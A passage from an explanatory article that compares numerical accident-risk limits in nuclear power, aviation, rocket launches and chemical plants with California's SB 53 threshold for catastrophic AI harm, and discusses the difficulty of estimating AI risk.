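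The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, gives the example of two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and the same operator. The original calculations put an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but some recalculation reduced the difference to twofold. If the calculated risks of two nearly identical reactors can differ that much, whether a plant falls just above or just below a limit is weak evidence about its safety.

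### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation limit comes from a rough calculation for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They therefore wanted all such faults together to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours.

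It was impractical to check that total by adding up every possible fault. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA adopted this figure in 1982 and keeps it because aircraft that meet it, along with the FAA's other requirements, have been acceptably safe in service.

A "catastrophic" failure would kill several people (at least two, for safety assessments), usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA allows less serious failures to happen more often. The limit is about one per ten million flight hours for failures that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and about one per 100,000 flight hours for failures that significantly reduce safety margins.

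To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once per billion flight hours, an aircraft manufacturer would need about three billion hours without that failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours. Manufacturers instead list the ways each system could fail, classify the consequences, and calculate the probability of dangerous combinations of failures. They check their assumptions with ground tests, flight tests and simulators.

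The calculation works only if the failures are independent or the analyst accounts for the links between them. Suppose two systems each fail once per 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once per ten billion hours, well within the limit. But if just 1% of the first system's failures also disable the second, both fail together about once per ten million hours, which is 100 times as often as the limit allows. Manufacturers therefore have to look for shared causes, such as fire, lightning or a maintenance mistake.

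The FAA also limits its reliance on these numbers. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) updated the underlying regulation, but the FAA has used the numbers this way since the 1970s.

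Complex software is the part of an aircraft most like an AI model, and it may be impossible to test exhaustively because it can be in too many states. For such systems, manufacturers can use "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The process is stricter when the possible consequences of a failure are worse. It gives confidence in how engineers built the software, but it doesn't measure a failure rate.

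The FAA also doesn't think it is feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. A manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it has checked that the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. The current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times, as a 2020 law required. Congress passed that law after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The pilots had not responded to a faulty flight-control system as Boeing had assumed.

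### Rocket launches and chemical plants

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, but there it limits expected harm. Its Part 450 launch rules allow an average of no more than 0.0001 casualties among the public per launch. A casualty is a death or a serious injury, which California's SB 53 also counts together. The operator estimates how the rocket might fail at each stage of flight, where the debris would land and how many people would be there.

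The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't separately restrict the chance of an accident with many casualties. Another rule caps the risk to any one person at 1 in a million per launch.

New rockets, like new AI models, have no track record. When operators estimate a new rocket's chance of failure, the FAA requires them to take account of earlier rockets developed and launched by organisations with similar experience. Early flights of new rockets often fail, so this estimate is usually more cautious than the designer's own reliability calculation.

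For chemical plants, some countries limit the frequency of accidents according to the number of deaths. The Dutch government long used a guideline for hazardous sites that can be written as a formula:

**maximum yearly frequency of accidents with *N* or more deaths = 0.001 ÷ *N*²**

The formula applies to accidents with 10 or more deaths. It allows an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years, so the permitted frequency falls 100-fold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. For 50 deaths, the formula gives 0.001 ÷ 50² per year, or once in 2.5 million years.

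In its 2001 policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based the figure partly on Canvey Island, an area of oil and chemical sites on the Thames. The government had accepted the remaining risk there after detailed study and public debate, so HSE used it as a guide to what society would tolerate.

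The British figure is 500 times the Dutch one for the same number of deaths, but the two have different purposes. HSE normally treats a risk above its figure as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. If a risk is below the figure, the company still has to reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. HSE calls such a risk "tolerable", meaning that people accept it in return for benefits as long as the company keeps it under control. The Dutch figure was a guide that local authorities could exceed if they justified the decision.

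### When someone causes the failure on purpose

The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The FAA's definition of external events, such as lightning and bird strikes, likewise excludes sabotage and other intentional acts.

A saboteur might deliberately disable a pump and its backup at the same time, whereas an accidental pump failure isn't timed for when the backup is out of service. If an attacker knows how to defeat one safety system, they may also be able to defeat the other, so the backup would add little protection.

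Attackers also respond to defences. Suppose they divide their attempts equally between two methods that succeed 20% and 4% of the time, for an average of 12%. A new safeguard then reduces the first method's success rate to 1%. If they kept dividing their attempts equally, the average would fall to 2.5%, but if they noticed the safeguard and all switched to the second method, it would fall only to 4%. Past records can't show how many will switch, because nobody had a reason to switch before the safeguard existed.

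The NRC uses a description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to repel, called the "design basis threat", rather than a probability. It tests the plant's guards in mock attacks. The design basis threat is more like AI companies' capability thresholds than like core-damage frequency, because it specifies what an attacker can do but not how often one will try.

To help the government decide which threats deserved the most attention, the US Department of Homeland Security tried to calculate the probability of deliberate attacks in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. It used event trees to represent choices such as which pathogen terrorists would use and how they would spread it, and based the probabilities largely on expert judgement.

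The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, criticised the method in its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. It mainly objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions like chance events, although terrorists can observe defences and choose the attack that best serves their aims. It also found the model too complex and objected to presenting the results on a relative scale, which hid the absolute risks. It recommended that the government correct these problems before basing decisions on the assessment.

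The committee wanted models in which attackers choose among their options after seeing what defenders do. Such models can represent attackers switching methods, but they require assumptions about what attackers want and know. An AI developer would have to estimate how malicious users would respond to a refusal, for example by rewording the request, changing models or giving up. Righetti's and SaferAI's estimates include experts' judgements about attackers, but not calculations of how attackers would respond to each new defence.

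Research that makes pathogens more dangerous poses a risk of accidents as well as misuse, so failure rates should be more useful there. But two published estimates of the accident risk differ by a factor of more than a million. In a 2014 article in the journal *mBio*, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each year a laboratory worked on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such research, replied in the same journal with an estimate that, given his laboratory's precautions, its work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

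They disagreed mainly about whether records from other laboratories applied to a laboratory with extra precautions, and about how much each precaution reduced the risk. The US government then commissioned a large assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016. Because data on human error and accidents in such laboratories were poor, Gryphon mostly compared the risk of the modified pathogens with that of natural ones and did not try to determine the absolute probability.

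### What AI law lacks

The table compares the main limits with California's harm threshold for AI.

| Regime | Harm | Limit or benchmark | Main way of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safety goal | Prompt death of a person living near the plant | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Risk assessment, alongside detailed rules |
| US core-damage benchmark | Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Fault trees and event trees |
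| US airliner systems | Failure that would kill several people | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each failure | Failure analysis, tests and design rules |
| US rocket launches | Death or serious injury among the public | Average of 0.0001 per launch | Simulation of failures and debris |
| British hazardous sites | 50 or more deaths in one event | 1 in 5,000 per year | Risk assessment by the site's operator |
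| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None | Method chosen by the developer |

The closest match to SB 53 is the British criterion, which also applies to a single event harming about 50 people. A regulator could copy its probability, but would then have to decide what the limit applied to. The British limit covers one industrial site, whereas Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk covers attackers worldwide who could use any of several models. His central estimate of a 1.0% yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help is 50 times the British limit, and his baseline of 0.15%, without added help from AI, is more than seven times the limit.

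The other industries measure exposure in clear units, namely reactor-years, flight hours and launches. For AI, the unit could be a year in which a model is available. That would allow the same risk for a chatbot with 500 million users as for one with 5,000. A limit per million users would allow the popular chatbot 100,000 times as much risk, although a single user might be enough to cause a disaster. Neither unit would suit a model that causes harm inside the company before anyone outside can use it.

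The other industries also have records of failures. Even before the first meltdown, Rasmussen's team had data on many failures of pumps, pipes and valves. The nearest equivalents for AI are how often safeguards miss a dangerous request and how often novices complete a laboratory task, but both can change with every new model. Murray and colleagues find little data on harm that can be directly linked to AI.

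Nuclear engineers and aircraft manufacturers also have methods that their regulators recognise. The FAA's guidance refers manufacturers to published industry standards for fault trees and other kinds of analysis, though it lets them propose alternatives. The EU requires AI developers to set their own risk tiers but lets them choose the method. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models, and rapid technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus.

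### Nuclear power also began without a method

Supporters of numerical limits for AI can reply that nuclear power once lacked an agreed method too. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a March 1972 meeting between Rasmussen and Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission. Hanauer found the plan for the study persuasive but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

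The study's probabilities were not reliable enough to set policy, but it identified weaknesses that earlier analyses had missed and gave later researchers a method to improve. In May 1979, a few months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, the NRC's advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals. The committee accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for decisions, but thought numerical goals would provide a standard for that judgement. By that argument, AI developers should start publishing risk models now and treat the results as provisional.

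The NRC's historian attributes many of the early study's troubles to the Atomic Energy Commission's role as a promoter of nuclear power, since officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. A company that estimates the risk from its own AI model just before release has a similar reason to want a low number. After the Lewis review, the NRC promised to take the steps needed to make effective peer review a regular part of its risk assessments.

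The NRC endorsed its core-damage benchmark in 1990, 23 years after Farmer proposed his limit. In the meantime, regulators required containment buildings and backup cooling systems, and could refuse a licence to a plant that lacked them. They could do this without a reliable estimate of the probability of an accident. US state laws on frontier AI don't require specific safeguards of this kind, and a developer in California doesn't need the state's permission to release a model.

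Reactors also changed slowly enough for engineers to correct their estimates using operating records. A plant that began operating in 1975 might still be running decades later. A leading AI model can be obsolete within a year, before researchers have finished a laboratory trial or an expert survey about it. Data on one model may still help with the next, as the FAA assumes for new rockets, but only if the models and their users are similar enough.
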